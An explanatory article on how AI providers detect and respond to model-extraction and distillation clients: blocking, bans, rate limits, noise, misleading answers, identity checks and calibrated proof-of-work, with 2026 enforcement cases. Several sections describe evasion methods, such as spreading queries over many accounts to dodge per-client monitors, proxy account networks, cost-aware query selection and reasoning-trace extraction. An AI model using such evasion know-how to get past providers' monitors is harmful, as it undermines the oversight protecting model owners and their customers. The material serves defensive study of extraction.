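# Responses to clients flagged for model extraction: blocking, degrading or misleading their outputs

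## What follows when an extraction monitor flags a client

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to AI models over the internet. A customer sends queries to the model and receives answers, while the model itself stays on the provider's computers. In model extraction, a client copies the model using only its answers, by sending many queries and training a second model, the clone, on the results. Providers run monitors to detect this, and when a monitor flags a client, the provider has to decide how to respond. It can refuse the query, close the account, slow the client down, make the answers less precise or return wrong answers. These responses differ in how much they damage the clone and in how they affect customers flagged by mistake.

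### Copying a model through its answers

The clearest examples of extraction are small-scale. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes with about 98% accuracy. Their simulated attacker had the classifier label ten real images of each digit and trained a first clone on those hundred answers. It then altered the images in small steps, had the altered versions labelled too, and retrained the clone. After 102,400 queries, the clone's agreement with the original on the test images reached 97.9%. Extraction can work even when each answer contains little information. Some classifiers return a soft label, which gives the probability of every class, while others return a hard label, which gives only the top class. In a comparison on real images, soft labels raised the clone's agreement with the original by at most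 three percentage points over hard labels.

Training a student model on text from a teacher language model is a form of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that much distillation is legitimate, since AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes illicit, or adversarial, when the teacher's owner forbids it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs or reasoning to help build another. A single request in such a campaign can look ordinary, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, in campaigns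 that it attributes to three Chinese laboratories.

### What the monitor reports

Because a single query reveals so little, many detectors are stateful monitors, which assess a client by its query history. VarDetect, a monitor for image classifiers (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021, *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*), scores an account by how far its most recent queries (100 in their tests) lie from the data behind the model. A security team can set several thresholds on that score, each with a more severe alarm, and inspect the account when an alarm goes off. Pal and colleagues decided against alarms on single queries because honest users occasionally send odd ones, which would trigger too many alarms for the team to handle. PRADA, Juuti and colleagues' detector, gives a yes or no for each client once it has enough queries. It recomputes the result with every new query, so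 the flag can lapse if the client's traffic changes.

A flag can attach to a request, an account or a group of accounts. Anthropic uses all three levels. Some of its classifiers can stop an individual request, and other tools search for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. The level matters because a group flag can justify action against accounts that would each look harmless alone.

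Every threshold also produces mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate traffic or clients that the monitor flags. Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign. At a lenient setting, it missed one of their attacks. At a stricter setting, it caught the attack after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms on a simulated self-driving car, which photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The car's pictures closely resemble one another, as do those of an attacker who changes images a little at a time, so a provider that sees such a flag may be dealing with either client.

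### Clone quality and service quality

Two measures describe how good a clone is. Accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly. Agreement is the share on which it gives the same label as the original, right or wrong. A perfect copy of a classifier with 98% accuracy would also have 98% accuracy, but its agreement would be 100% because it would repeat the original's errors. A defence's effect on the clone has to be weighed against its effect on legitimate clients, which includes whether they get an answer, how soon, and how often it is right. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, single out this trade-off between protection and usefulness as a critical challenge for existing defences.

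Pal and colleagues tested how well blocking works against attackers and whether it also affects legitimate clients. An attacker with 100,000 queries sent a road-sign classifier photographs of unrelated things and obtained a clone with 93.96% accuracy. When VarDetect blocked this attacker at a threshold of 0.25, the clone's accuracy fell to 6.74%. Blocking was less effective against an attacker who altered a few real sign images, reducing the clone's accuracy from 90.44% to 54.07%. In a companion test, the same threshold also flagged a legitimate client whose pictures showed kinds of sign missing from the classifier's training data. A threshold of 0.5 did not flag that client and still caught all three types of attack in the test, but at 1.0 the monitor missed the attacker with unrelated photographs. Pal and colleagues could find this narrow workable range only because they knew which clients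 were attackers.

For language models, companies tend to publish how much data distillers collect rather than how good the resulting clones are. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, but clone quality need not fall in proportion. The digit clone already had 82.9% agreement after its first hundred answers, about a thousandth of the final number. The amount of data harvested is therefore a poor measure of clone quality. The digit result can't be used to estimate how much a distilled language model would suffer, because a language model has vastly more to copy than ten digits.

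### One flagged client, five responses

Suppose the road-sign service flags an account and does not know whether a car or a cloner is behind it.

**Refusal** withholds a single answer. The client gets an error or an empty response instead of a label, knows at once that something stopped the request, and can send the next one. How much more it learns depends on the message, and language-model providers sometimes include a lot of detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for developers, describes a blocked request as returning a normal response marked "refusal", with a field that names the policy area. The client can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. According to Anthropic's billing guide for its Fable 5 model, the field also identifies which classifier blocked the request. A sample response from AWS, Amazon's cloud business,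 has an empty answer, a category (cybersecurity) and a sentence of explanation. These details help a customer whom the monitor flagged by mistake, but they also give an attacker information about whether, when and why the monitor fired, which is known as alarm leakage.

Clients can also be charged for refused requests. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its distillation classifier blocks before any output, but not for those blocked at that stage in most other categories. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that the categories it charges for have its lowest false positive rates. The few honest customers blocked by mistake in these categories are still charged.

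**A ban** ends the account. Every later request fails, so the client will almost certainly notice, though the provider need not explain which queries caused the ban. The attacker keeps whatever it has already collected. In the road-sign case, that would be a weak clone, with about 32% agreement by Juuti and colleagues' estimate for the moment of the alarm. The attacker may open or buy a replacement account and continue collecting. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The driving company has one account and a product that depends on it, so it loses its sign reader until somebody hears its appeal.

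**Slowing or verifying** the client lets it keep using the service on stricter terms. Zhao and colleagues list rate limits and user authentication among a defender's tools. The client notices a wait, a quota message or a demand for documents. At one query a second, a single account would need more than 28 hours to make the 102,400 queries of the digit attack, but a hundred accounts would need only 17 minutes. The limit would not affect a customer who reads a few signs a minute, but it would hold up requests from a car that sends many frames a second.

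**Noise** changes the probabilities in the answer. Where the classifier would have returned 90% for one speed limit and 6% for another, the flagged client might see 78% and 15%. The car still reads the sign correctly. An attacker who trains on soft labels learns distorted probabilities, and may not notice without comparing repeated answers or already knowing what to expect. *D-ADD* (2025) describes noise that preserves the top class as offering almost no protection against attacks that use hard labels, because discarding everything except the top class removes the noise. Juuti and colleagues had dismissed this defence for the same reason. Stronger noise, which sometimes changes the top class, also affects hard-label attackers, but it can make the car misread signs.

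**Misleading answers** are the most extreme response. The client receives a confident label in the usual format, but the label is wrong. Adaptive misinformation is a defence that does this only for suspicious queries and answers the rest correctly. The language-model counterpart is silent degradation, in which a flagged client gets worse text without being told. Neither response reveals that the client has been flagged. This appeals to providers, but it is dangerous for a car that relies on the model to read road signs, because its software has no indication that a speed limit of 80 is wrong when the sign reads 50.

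A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on distillation by Chinese AI companies recommends that US developers "subtly alter" responses to suspected malicious distillation. It also describes distillers whose quality checks can detect countermeasures, so a client may notice altered responses even if the developer doesn't disclose them.

Customers have also objected to secrecy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic changed its policy in June 2026 after criticism for quietly downgrading requests about developing frontier language models, a different target from extraction. Under the new policy, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, users see each time a flagged request switches to another model, Opus 4.8.

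### What PRADA's authors proposed

The choice between blocking and deceiving flagged clients dates back to the early detection papers. Juuti and colleagues discuss it in a paragraph headed "Countermeasures". They call blocking the straightforward option, but their claim that it would be effective refers to "single-client models protected by local isolation", meaning a model on one person's device, behind hardware protections, where a blocked attacker has no second account to use. The claim does not cover cloud services, where an attacker can use several accounts. They concede that an attacker can evade their detector, PRADA, by spreading queries over enough clients, because it analyses each client separately.

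Their alternative is to degrade the clone by altering predictions after the alarm, returning the class that the model ranks second or third. Their attacker nudges an image until the label changes, and takes the change as evidence that the image has crossed the boundary between two classes. If the provider reports a change that has not happened, the clone learns a boundary in the wrong place. A runner-up class "may plausibly deceive the adversary", whereas a random one might look absurd.

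It is a good idea in outline, but Juuti and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments measure only how soon PRADA raises the alarm and how often it does so wrongly. Later, *D-ADD* found PRADA insensitive to generic cloning attacks, including one that queries with ordinary images from an unrelated dataset, and Pal and colleagues make a similar criticism. An attacker whom the monitor misses keeps receiving correct answers, whatever the planned response to an alarm.

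### Protections that need no flag

Providers can cover part of that gap with protections that apply to everyone. They can return only hard labels, round the probabilities, cap every customer's queries or add noise to every answer. Pal and colleagues cite a 2019 design by Zheng and colleagues for two-class classifiers, which deliberately returns the wrong label with a low probability. Language-model companies can withhold from all customers the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Providers can also make sign-up checks stricter. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that attackers most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

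A universal protection cannot reveal an alarm because it does not use one. It reduces accuracy for every customer, whereas a response to a flag harms only the legitimate customers whom the monitor flags by mistake. Let *A* be the normal accuracy of the service, *f* the false positive rate among clients and *R* the accuracy that a flagged client receives. If all clients send equally many queries, the average accuracy for legitimate clients is (1 − *f*)*A* + *fR*. If *A* is 98%, *f* is 1% and the service refuses flagged clients outright, *R* is zero and the average is about 97%. Universal noise that adds one error per hundred queries gives the same average, but it affects every customer slightly, while refusal denies service entirely to one legitimate customer in a hundred and leaves the rest unaffected.

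Under the universal noise, the attacker still collects labels that are 97% right, which are good for training a clone. A flag lets the provider be as harsh as it likes towards that one client, but a harsher response also does more harm to an honest customer who is flagged by mistake. Some designs combine the two by adding noise to every answer and increasing it as the client's score rises.

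## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

How harsh a response should be depends on how likely the flagged client is to be copying the model. That likelihood can be low even when the monitor is good, because honest customers far outnumber extractors.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to extractors. Its monitor flags 90% of the extractors and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 honest customers. That makes 900 extractors and 999 honest customers, so only about 47% of the flagged accounts belong to extractors. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more honest customers than extractors.

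Let *e* be the share of accounts that belong to extractors, *d* the share of extractors that the monitor catches and *f* its false positive rate. The guilty share of flagged accounts is then *ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*). Better detection hardly improves this share. If the monitor in the example caught every extractor, it would rise only to 50%. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 90%. It would fall to 8% with a false positive rate of 1%, or with the original rate and only 100 extractors instead of 1,000.

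People tend to overlook how rarely the thing they are looking for occurs, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a computer network that produced a million log records a day, about twenty of them from intruders. If a detector caught all twenty, two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring the alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. If the response is automatic, nobody can disregard a false alarm before it affects a customer.

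### The expected-loss rule

A 47% chance of guilt may still justify some responses. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged client is an extractor, *C* the harm a response does to an innocent client and *B* the benefit of using it on a guilty one. The provider should act when the expected benefit, *pB*, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − *p*)*C*, which is true when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general form of this rule for decisions where one kind of error is worse than the other. In one example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss would be so large if it were fraudulent. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Here the baseline is leaving the account alone, so *C* and *B* count only what changes when the provider acts.

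The figures below are invented. Silent degradation has the highest *C* because its errors go unnoticed, and the highest *B* on the assumption that the extractor keeps collecting spoiled data.

| Response | *C*, harm if innocent | *B*, benefit if guilty | Threshold | Net result if used on all 1,899 flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | $20 | $80 | 20% | gain of $52,020 |
| Ban | $600 | $200 | 75% | loss of $419,400 |
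| Silent degradation | $2,700 | $300 | 90% | loss of $2,427,300 |

No single threshold suits all three responses. At 20%, the provider would ban hundreds of honest customers, and at 90%, it would leave most extractors running at full speed. The thresholds also depend on circumstances. If banned extractors soon resume from replacement accounts, the benefit of a ban might fall to $50, which would raise the threshold for banning to 92%.

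Passing a threshold only means that a response is better than doing nothing. At 80%, a ban is worth $40 per account on average, but a rate limit is worth $60. The ban becomes the better of the two at about 83%, where its extra benefit starts to outweigh its extra harm. Silent degradation becomes better than the ban only at about 95%.

All this requires *p* to be a real probability, and a monitor's score often isn't one. Elkan notes that some common classifiers rank cases well but give estimates too close to 0 or 1, and he recommends setting the threshold by experiment. The training data can distort the score too. Suppose engineers train a monitor on equal numbers of extractors and honest clients, and it gives an account a 90% chance of guilt, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one client in 1,000 is actually an extractor, the odds are 999 times smaller, and the chance of guilt is about 0.9%.

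### A ladder of responses

These comparisons favor gentle responses when the evidence is weak and harsher ones as it gets stronger. The percentages come from the invented costs, so a provider with different costs would set different thresholds.

| Chance of guilt | Response | Evidence for moving up | Evidence for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Keep watching | The score stays high as new queries arrive | The score falls as the traffic changes |
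| 20% to 83% | Limit the rate or set puzzles, and check identity where the result could change the decision | A link to accounts already banned, or false documents | A passed check, or a business that explains the odd traffic |
| 83% to 95% | Ban | Proof that the account belongs to a known campaign | A successful appeal |
| Above 95% | Silent degradation, if the provider is willing to use it at all | None needed | Any credible sign of an honest user |

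In the example, the flagged accounts belong to 900 extractors and 999 honest customers, so the chance that any one of them is an extractor is about 47%. Suppose the provider then finds that one flagged account shares a payment card with accounts it banned earlier. If 50% of the flagged extractors share a card in this way but only 5% of the flagged honest customers do, that describes 450 extractors and about 50 honest customers. The chance that the account is an extractor rises to 90%, and the provider's response moves up to a ban.

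New evidence only counts this much if it is independent of the old. The self-driving car that uses the road-sign service would set off a second detector of near-identical pictures for the same reason it set off the first, so the second alarm would add little evidence of extraction.

The provider can also wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for networks where hackers are rare, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. But a client can extract much of a model during the wait. The clone of the digit classifier learned most of what it would learn from its first hundred answers. A mild limit during the wait reduces how much the client extracts.

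Anthropic describes a shorter scale of responses in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). When it is confident that requests belong to an illicit distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the associated accounts. When the evidence is weaker, such as signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, its systems can require proof of identity. Accounts that don't provide it lose access.

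### Request, account or organisation

The provider also has to decide whether a response applies to a single request or to the whole account. Refusing one request does little harm to an honest customer, so it need not require overwhelming evidence. But errors accumulate over many requests. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, independently of one another, an honest account that sends 1,000 requests a day will be flagged at least once on about 63% of days. Banning accounts after a single flagged request would soon remove most heavy users. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider says whether it is measured per request or per account.

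Judging a whole account gives the monitor more evidence, but distillers keep each account's traffic small. Anthropic says that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, sent more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days in March and April 2026. That is an average of about 13 requests per account per day, which is unremarkable for a developer.

Linking accounts makes such weak evidence useful. Suppose an extractor is only 1.5 times as likely as an honest customer to produce the traffic seen on each account. For a single account, this raises the chance that it belongs to an extractor from 0.1% to only 0.15%. If twenty such accounts belong to the same operator, and each supplies independent evidence, the factors multiply to about 3,300 and the chance that the operator is an extractor reaches 77%. Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead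 of banning them one by one, so that it can act against the whole operation.

This depends on the links being right, and they often run through shared middlemen. Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case, an account behind a biology grant application turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Sharing an address or proxy therefore does not show that two users work together. When credentials are stolen, the account's owner is a victim, and disabling the stolen key is a better response than banning the owner. Mistakes also do more harm when a ban covers a whole organisation, because everyone who works there loses access.

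### Rate limits

How much a rate limit helps depends on how many answers the attacker needs. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared eight attacks on image classifiers. One, DataFree, generates its own images and needed 20 million queries to copy a classifier of everyday objects and animals. At 10,000 queries a day, that would take more than five years. Another, MixMatch, learns from a supply of realistic unlabelled images as well as from the answers. It needed only 100 queries, too few for any practical daily limit to prevent, to produce a digit classifier that was 98.0% accurate.

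The number of queries is also a poor measure of what the client is learning. Dziedzic and colleagues found that an attacker with unrelated images could build a clone as accurate as one trained on an ordinary user's answers, using the same number of queries. In their digit test, the clone trained on 10,000 of the attacker's answers was 98.7% accurate, and the one trained on 10,000 of the ordinary user's answers was 98.4% accurate. They concluded that counting queries alone was ineffective.

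Limits on single accounts are weaker still against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. Anthropic observed Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, relay almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. A useful limit would have to cover the linked accounts together, so the provider would first have to find the links.

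Honest use is uneven too. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, examined about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider to see whom an anti-spam limit would affect. A daily limit of four times the average for legitimate email would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending all their messages. With the paper's two proposed limits converted to hourly ones, of 83 and 11 messages, the share rose to 5% and 13%, because people switch on a computer and send everything at once. AI customers who process their work in batches would have the same trouble with a short time window. A daily or weekly allowance suits them better and still caps the attacker's total.

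### Identity checks

An identity check differs from the other intermediate responses because it produces new evidence. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Somebody acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, holds the images. Customers get several attempts and can then use a help form. Anyone who believes a ban was wrong can submit an appeal form.

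Identity verification is harder for some customers than others. Anthropic does not accept scans, student cards or digital driving licences, so a customer with nothing else cannot pass. Some people also object to being asked for identification at all. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported worries about how the company would store and use the data.

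How much the result should change the response to an account depends on how often extractors and honest customers fail. Suppose 80% of the flagged extractors fail or give up, and so do 20% of the flagged honest customers. An account that passes then has an 18% chance of being guilty, just low enough to lift the rate limit. An account that fails has a 78% chance, which still isn't high enough to make a ban better than a rate limit at the invented costs. If only 5% of honest customers fail, a failing account has a 94% chance of being guilty, and a ban makes sense. Anthropic's policy of banning accounts that fail is reasonable only if honest customers seldom do, so the extra attempts and help are part of what justifies the ban, because they make honest customers less likely to fail.

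Passing an identity check shows who a customer is, but not what they intend to do with the answers. Anthropic says MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. A shell company can have a real name and registration number, so it may pass the check. Checks make new accounts harder to open more reliably than they expose a well-funded organisation.

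### Calibrated proof of work

Proof of work requires a client's computer to solve a puzzle before the client can read an answer. The puzzle takes much more computation to solve than to check. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992 as a defence against junk email. Dziedzic and colleagues adapted it to counter model extraction by keeping the answers correct but setting harder puzzles for clients who appear to be learning an unusual amount from them.

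To estimate how much a client learns, the provider divides its training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each (250 teachers in the digit experiment). Each teacher votes on the client's query. If nearly all agree, the answer reveals little about any particular part of the data, since almost any part would have led to the same label. If the vote is split, the answer depends more on particular training examples. This method, PATE, comes from research on differential privacy, which measures how much an output can reveal about the data behind it.

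The calculation estimates how likely random noise is to change the winner of the vote. Let *w* be the winning label's votes, *n* the votes for another label and σ the size of the noise. The estimate is ½ Σ erfc((*w* − *n*) / 2σ), summed over all the losing labels, where erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the winning margin grows. With σ at 10, as in the digit experiment, a vote of 240 to 10 gives practically zero, while 130 to 120 gives about 0.24. PATE converts this estimate into a privacy loss for the query, and the provider keeps a running total for each client. The teachers only measure the privacy loss, and the client still gets its answer from the original model.

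The total then sets the difficulty of the puzzle. A simple model, fitted to the records of legitimate users, predicts the total after a given number of queries. The difference between the actual and predicted totals, *x*, determines the required solving time through the formula *a*ˣ. Dziedzic and colleagues set *a* to 1.0075, so the time doubles whenever the difference grows by about 93. They chose this value so that a legitimate user's total time would at most double.

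The puzzle is a version of Hashcash, an older anti-spam system. The server sends a string of characters, and the client tries different endings until a scrambling function, called a hash, gives a result that starts with enough zeros. A puzzle that requires *k* binary zeros takes 2ᵏ tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with one try. The original Hashcash counted zeros in base 16, where each extra zero multiplies the work by sixteen, which was too large a step for fine adjustments to the wait.

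The results for the classifier of everyday objects and animals show whom the puzzles slowed down:

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a clone trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with photographs of other subjects | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| DataFree, with invented images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
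| MixMatch, with realistic images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The ordinary user waited 23% longer here, 14% longer with digits and 3% longer with photographs of house numbers. The attacker with unrelated photographs took about 160 times as long. But the attacker using MixMatch, which produced the best clone, waited almost the same time as the ordinary user because the images looked like normal traffic. The puzzles take longer for unusual queries, which an attacker with suitable data doesn't need to send.

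For the same reason, the scheme could be hard on an honest customer with unusual data. Dziedzic and colleagues simulated ordinary users by drawing random images of the kind the classifier was trained on. A customer whose images differ from those could build up a high total just as an attacker does. That customer would still get correct answers eventually, so a mistake would do far less harm than a mistaken ban or misleading answers. Measuring the privacy cost also slows the provider, whose processing time for 64 house-number images rose from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds.

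Attackers who know about the scheme can choose queries with a lower cost. Dziedzic and colleagues found that this usually made the clone worse, but their appendix includes a less reassuring result. They tested an attacker who knew the exact cost of each query, using a variant of the cost measure designed for a single model. On house numbers, this attacker finished in 254 seconds, about the same as an ordinary user, with a clone that was 88.3% accurate. The attacker with unselected photographs needed 69 hours to reach 92.5%. The provider therefore has to keep its cost estimates secret.

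An attacker can also reduce the work by splitting queries among accounts. Under Dziedzic and colleagues' formula, ten accounts with a tenth of the excess each face much easier puzzles than one account with all of it. For an excess of 930, this cuts the total work by a factor of about fifty. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the attacker still has to solve puzzles for every account. They suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately to remove the advantage of splitting, but leave the idea for future work.

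The extra time may also cost an attacker little money. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, the 6.6 hours in the table would cost 33 cents, and an attacker spreading the puzzles over 100 processors would finish in about four minutes. In *Anubis*, Ormandy (2025) made a similar calculation for the software of that name, which sets puzzles for visitors to keep AI companies' crawlers off websites. He estimated that one small cloud machine could solve enough puzzles in about six minutes to get a week's access to all 11,508 sites he included. Meanwhile, people with slow devices complained about being shut out. K. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the Linux kernel's website, reported that scrapers were solving puzzles sixteen times harder than Anubis's default. Anubis and some further analysis still filtered out about 45% of all requests to the site, so puzzles can stop carelessly run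 bots even when more determined operators get through.

A provider could make the puzzles harder for everyone, but the history of anti-spam puzzles suggests that honest users would give up first. Laurie and Clayton calculated that, if spammers controlled a million hijacked computers, every email would need nearly six minutes of work to bring spam down to 1% of normal email. Many legitimate senders could not have kept up. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) likewise describes the need to solve puzzles even when nobody is attacking as an obstacle to wider use of proof of work.

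Setting hard puzzles only for suspects avoids that burden but makes the defence depend on the monitor again. *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical POW Exchange* (2007) proposed using a filter at least 99.9% accurate to make spam 1,000 times harder to send than wanted mail. About 65% of email was spam at the time of Laurie and Clayton's study. If the filter misclassified one in 1,000 spam messages and one in 1,000 wanted messages, more than 99.9% of the messages it penalised would be spam. If only one account in 1,000 were an extractor, a monitor with the same error rates would penalise as many innocent accounts as extractors.

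Language models would be harder to protect in this way. Dziedzic and colleagues tested only image classifiers, for which training 50 to 250 teachers was affordable. Training even 50 language models on separate parts of the data would be a major expense, so a provider would need a cheaper way to estimate what each answer reveals. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation also train large models, so they have far more computing power for solving the puzzles than an ordinary customer has.

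## Blocking requests and banning accounts

A clone cannot learn from an answer the provider never sent. Noise and misleading answers damage a clone only if the attacker fails to notice them or cannot remove them, but a block works immediately, whatever the attacker does with its data. Blocking is also honest, so a customer flagged by mistake can see that something is wrong and can appeal or use another supplier in the meantime. However, a block applies only to the requests or accounts the provider has found, and an extractor can usually get more accounts.

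### Refusing a request

*Combatting adversarial distillation* (OpenAI, November 2026) distinguishes between protecting single requests and disrupting coordinated campaigns. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the checks on a single request. OpenAI trains the model to decline attempts to obtain its reasoning trace, using past successful attacks as examples. One classifier examines the client's input. Another checks the output for leaked reasoning, including the values that the model passes to outside tools, since a leak there would not appear in the text of the answer.

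These checks screen each request regardless of which account sent it, so they apply to a replacement account from its first query. A distiller who returns with a hundred new accounts gains nothing unless some requests get through.

OpenAI measured how often attempts to extract its models' reasoning succeed, using six AI models as attackers and giving them only the information an outside customer would have. Against GPT-6 Astra, with the defences it had at its release in September 2026, attempts to recover the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they succeeded 0.2% of the time. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI changed both the model and its defences between the two tests, including how its systems handle stored reasoning, so the figures don't isolate the effect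 of refusals. Even at a success rate of 0.2%, one attempt in 500 succeeds, so an attacker can compensate by making many attempts if failed ones cost little.

All of these attacks targeted hidden reasoning. A distiller who asks ordinary questions and trains on the answers gives such a classifier little to detect, so stopping that traffic requires action against accounts.

### Closing an account or a network

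A provider closes an account by cancelling its login and its API keys, the codes a customer's software uses to identify itself. This requires the provider to identify the client rather than each suspicious query, so it also stops harmless-looking requests that no request classifier would have caught.

Closing a network of accounts takes more investigation. The provider starts with accounts it already suspects, looks for others that share their features, decides which have the same operator and closes them all together. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic says that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic used details in the requests to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the company. In Moonshot's case, such details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

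Closing a campaign's accounts together removes those that have not yet done enough to justify a ban, including the operator's spares. Closing them one at a time would warn the operator, who could move the traffic before the provider had found the rest. Waiting to close them together lets the campaign keep collecting answers during the investigation, although the provider can refuse its most suspicious requests.

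### Enforcement in 2026

In February, Anthropic announced that it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic acknowledged that bans had limits, calling the proxy networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaced each one it banned.

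The Decoder reported in *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* that Google complained the same month of a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. That is less than 1% of the traffic Anthropic attributed to MiniMax.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes OpenAI's main published case. The company first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. It banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the flaw that the campaign relied on. Fixing the flaw also protected OpenAI against accounts it had not found, which the bans could not do. OpenAI linked a core group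 of the users to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence for this.

By November, after a sharp rise over the summer, OpenAI was closing between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), says the company aims to leave copiers with less data, collected more slowly and at greater expense, which is a more modest goal than stopping them. The weekly total is not a good measure of progress towards that goal, because closures rise both when attackers open more accounts and when OpenAI gets better at finding them. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI did not say how often it blocks legitimate requests by mistake.

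The 90 to 99% cut in harvested data that Anthropic announced in October applies to its models' reasoning traces. In *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Reuters quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. If a campaign slowed down by the same factor, a harvest that used to take three months would take between two and a half and 25 years, and the model being copied would be obsolete long before the harvest ended.

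Bans account for an unknown part of that drop. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 许 reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. But Anthropic had also restricted access to stored reasoning, introduced a new two-stage classifier and set tighter usage limits for accounts that kept trying, and it gave a single estimate for all these measures together. The estimate also covers only Anthropic's own platform and would leave out any extraction the company did not recognise.

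Distillers can still learn from a model's outputs when its full reasoning is hidden. 许 reports a test by Anthropic in which a model trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while a model trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. Distillers who lose access to the full traces may therefore still have good reason to collect what remains visible, and bans are needed to stop them.

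Blocking also costs the provider money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Anthropic points out that the lost revenue gives companies a reason to do nothing.

### The Alibaba campaign

The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic says it has measured shows that a ban can achieve little when the operator has prepared for it. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for three companies. The operators sought the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, mostly on software engineering and other long tasks. At the campaign's peak, they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than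 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba hid their origin with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

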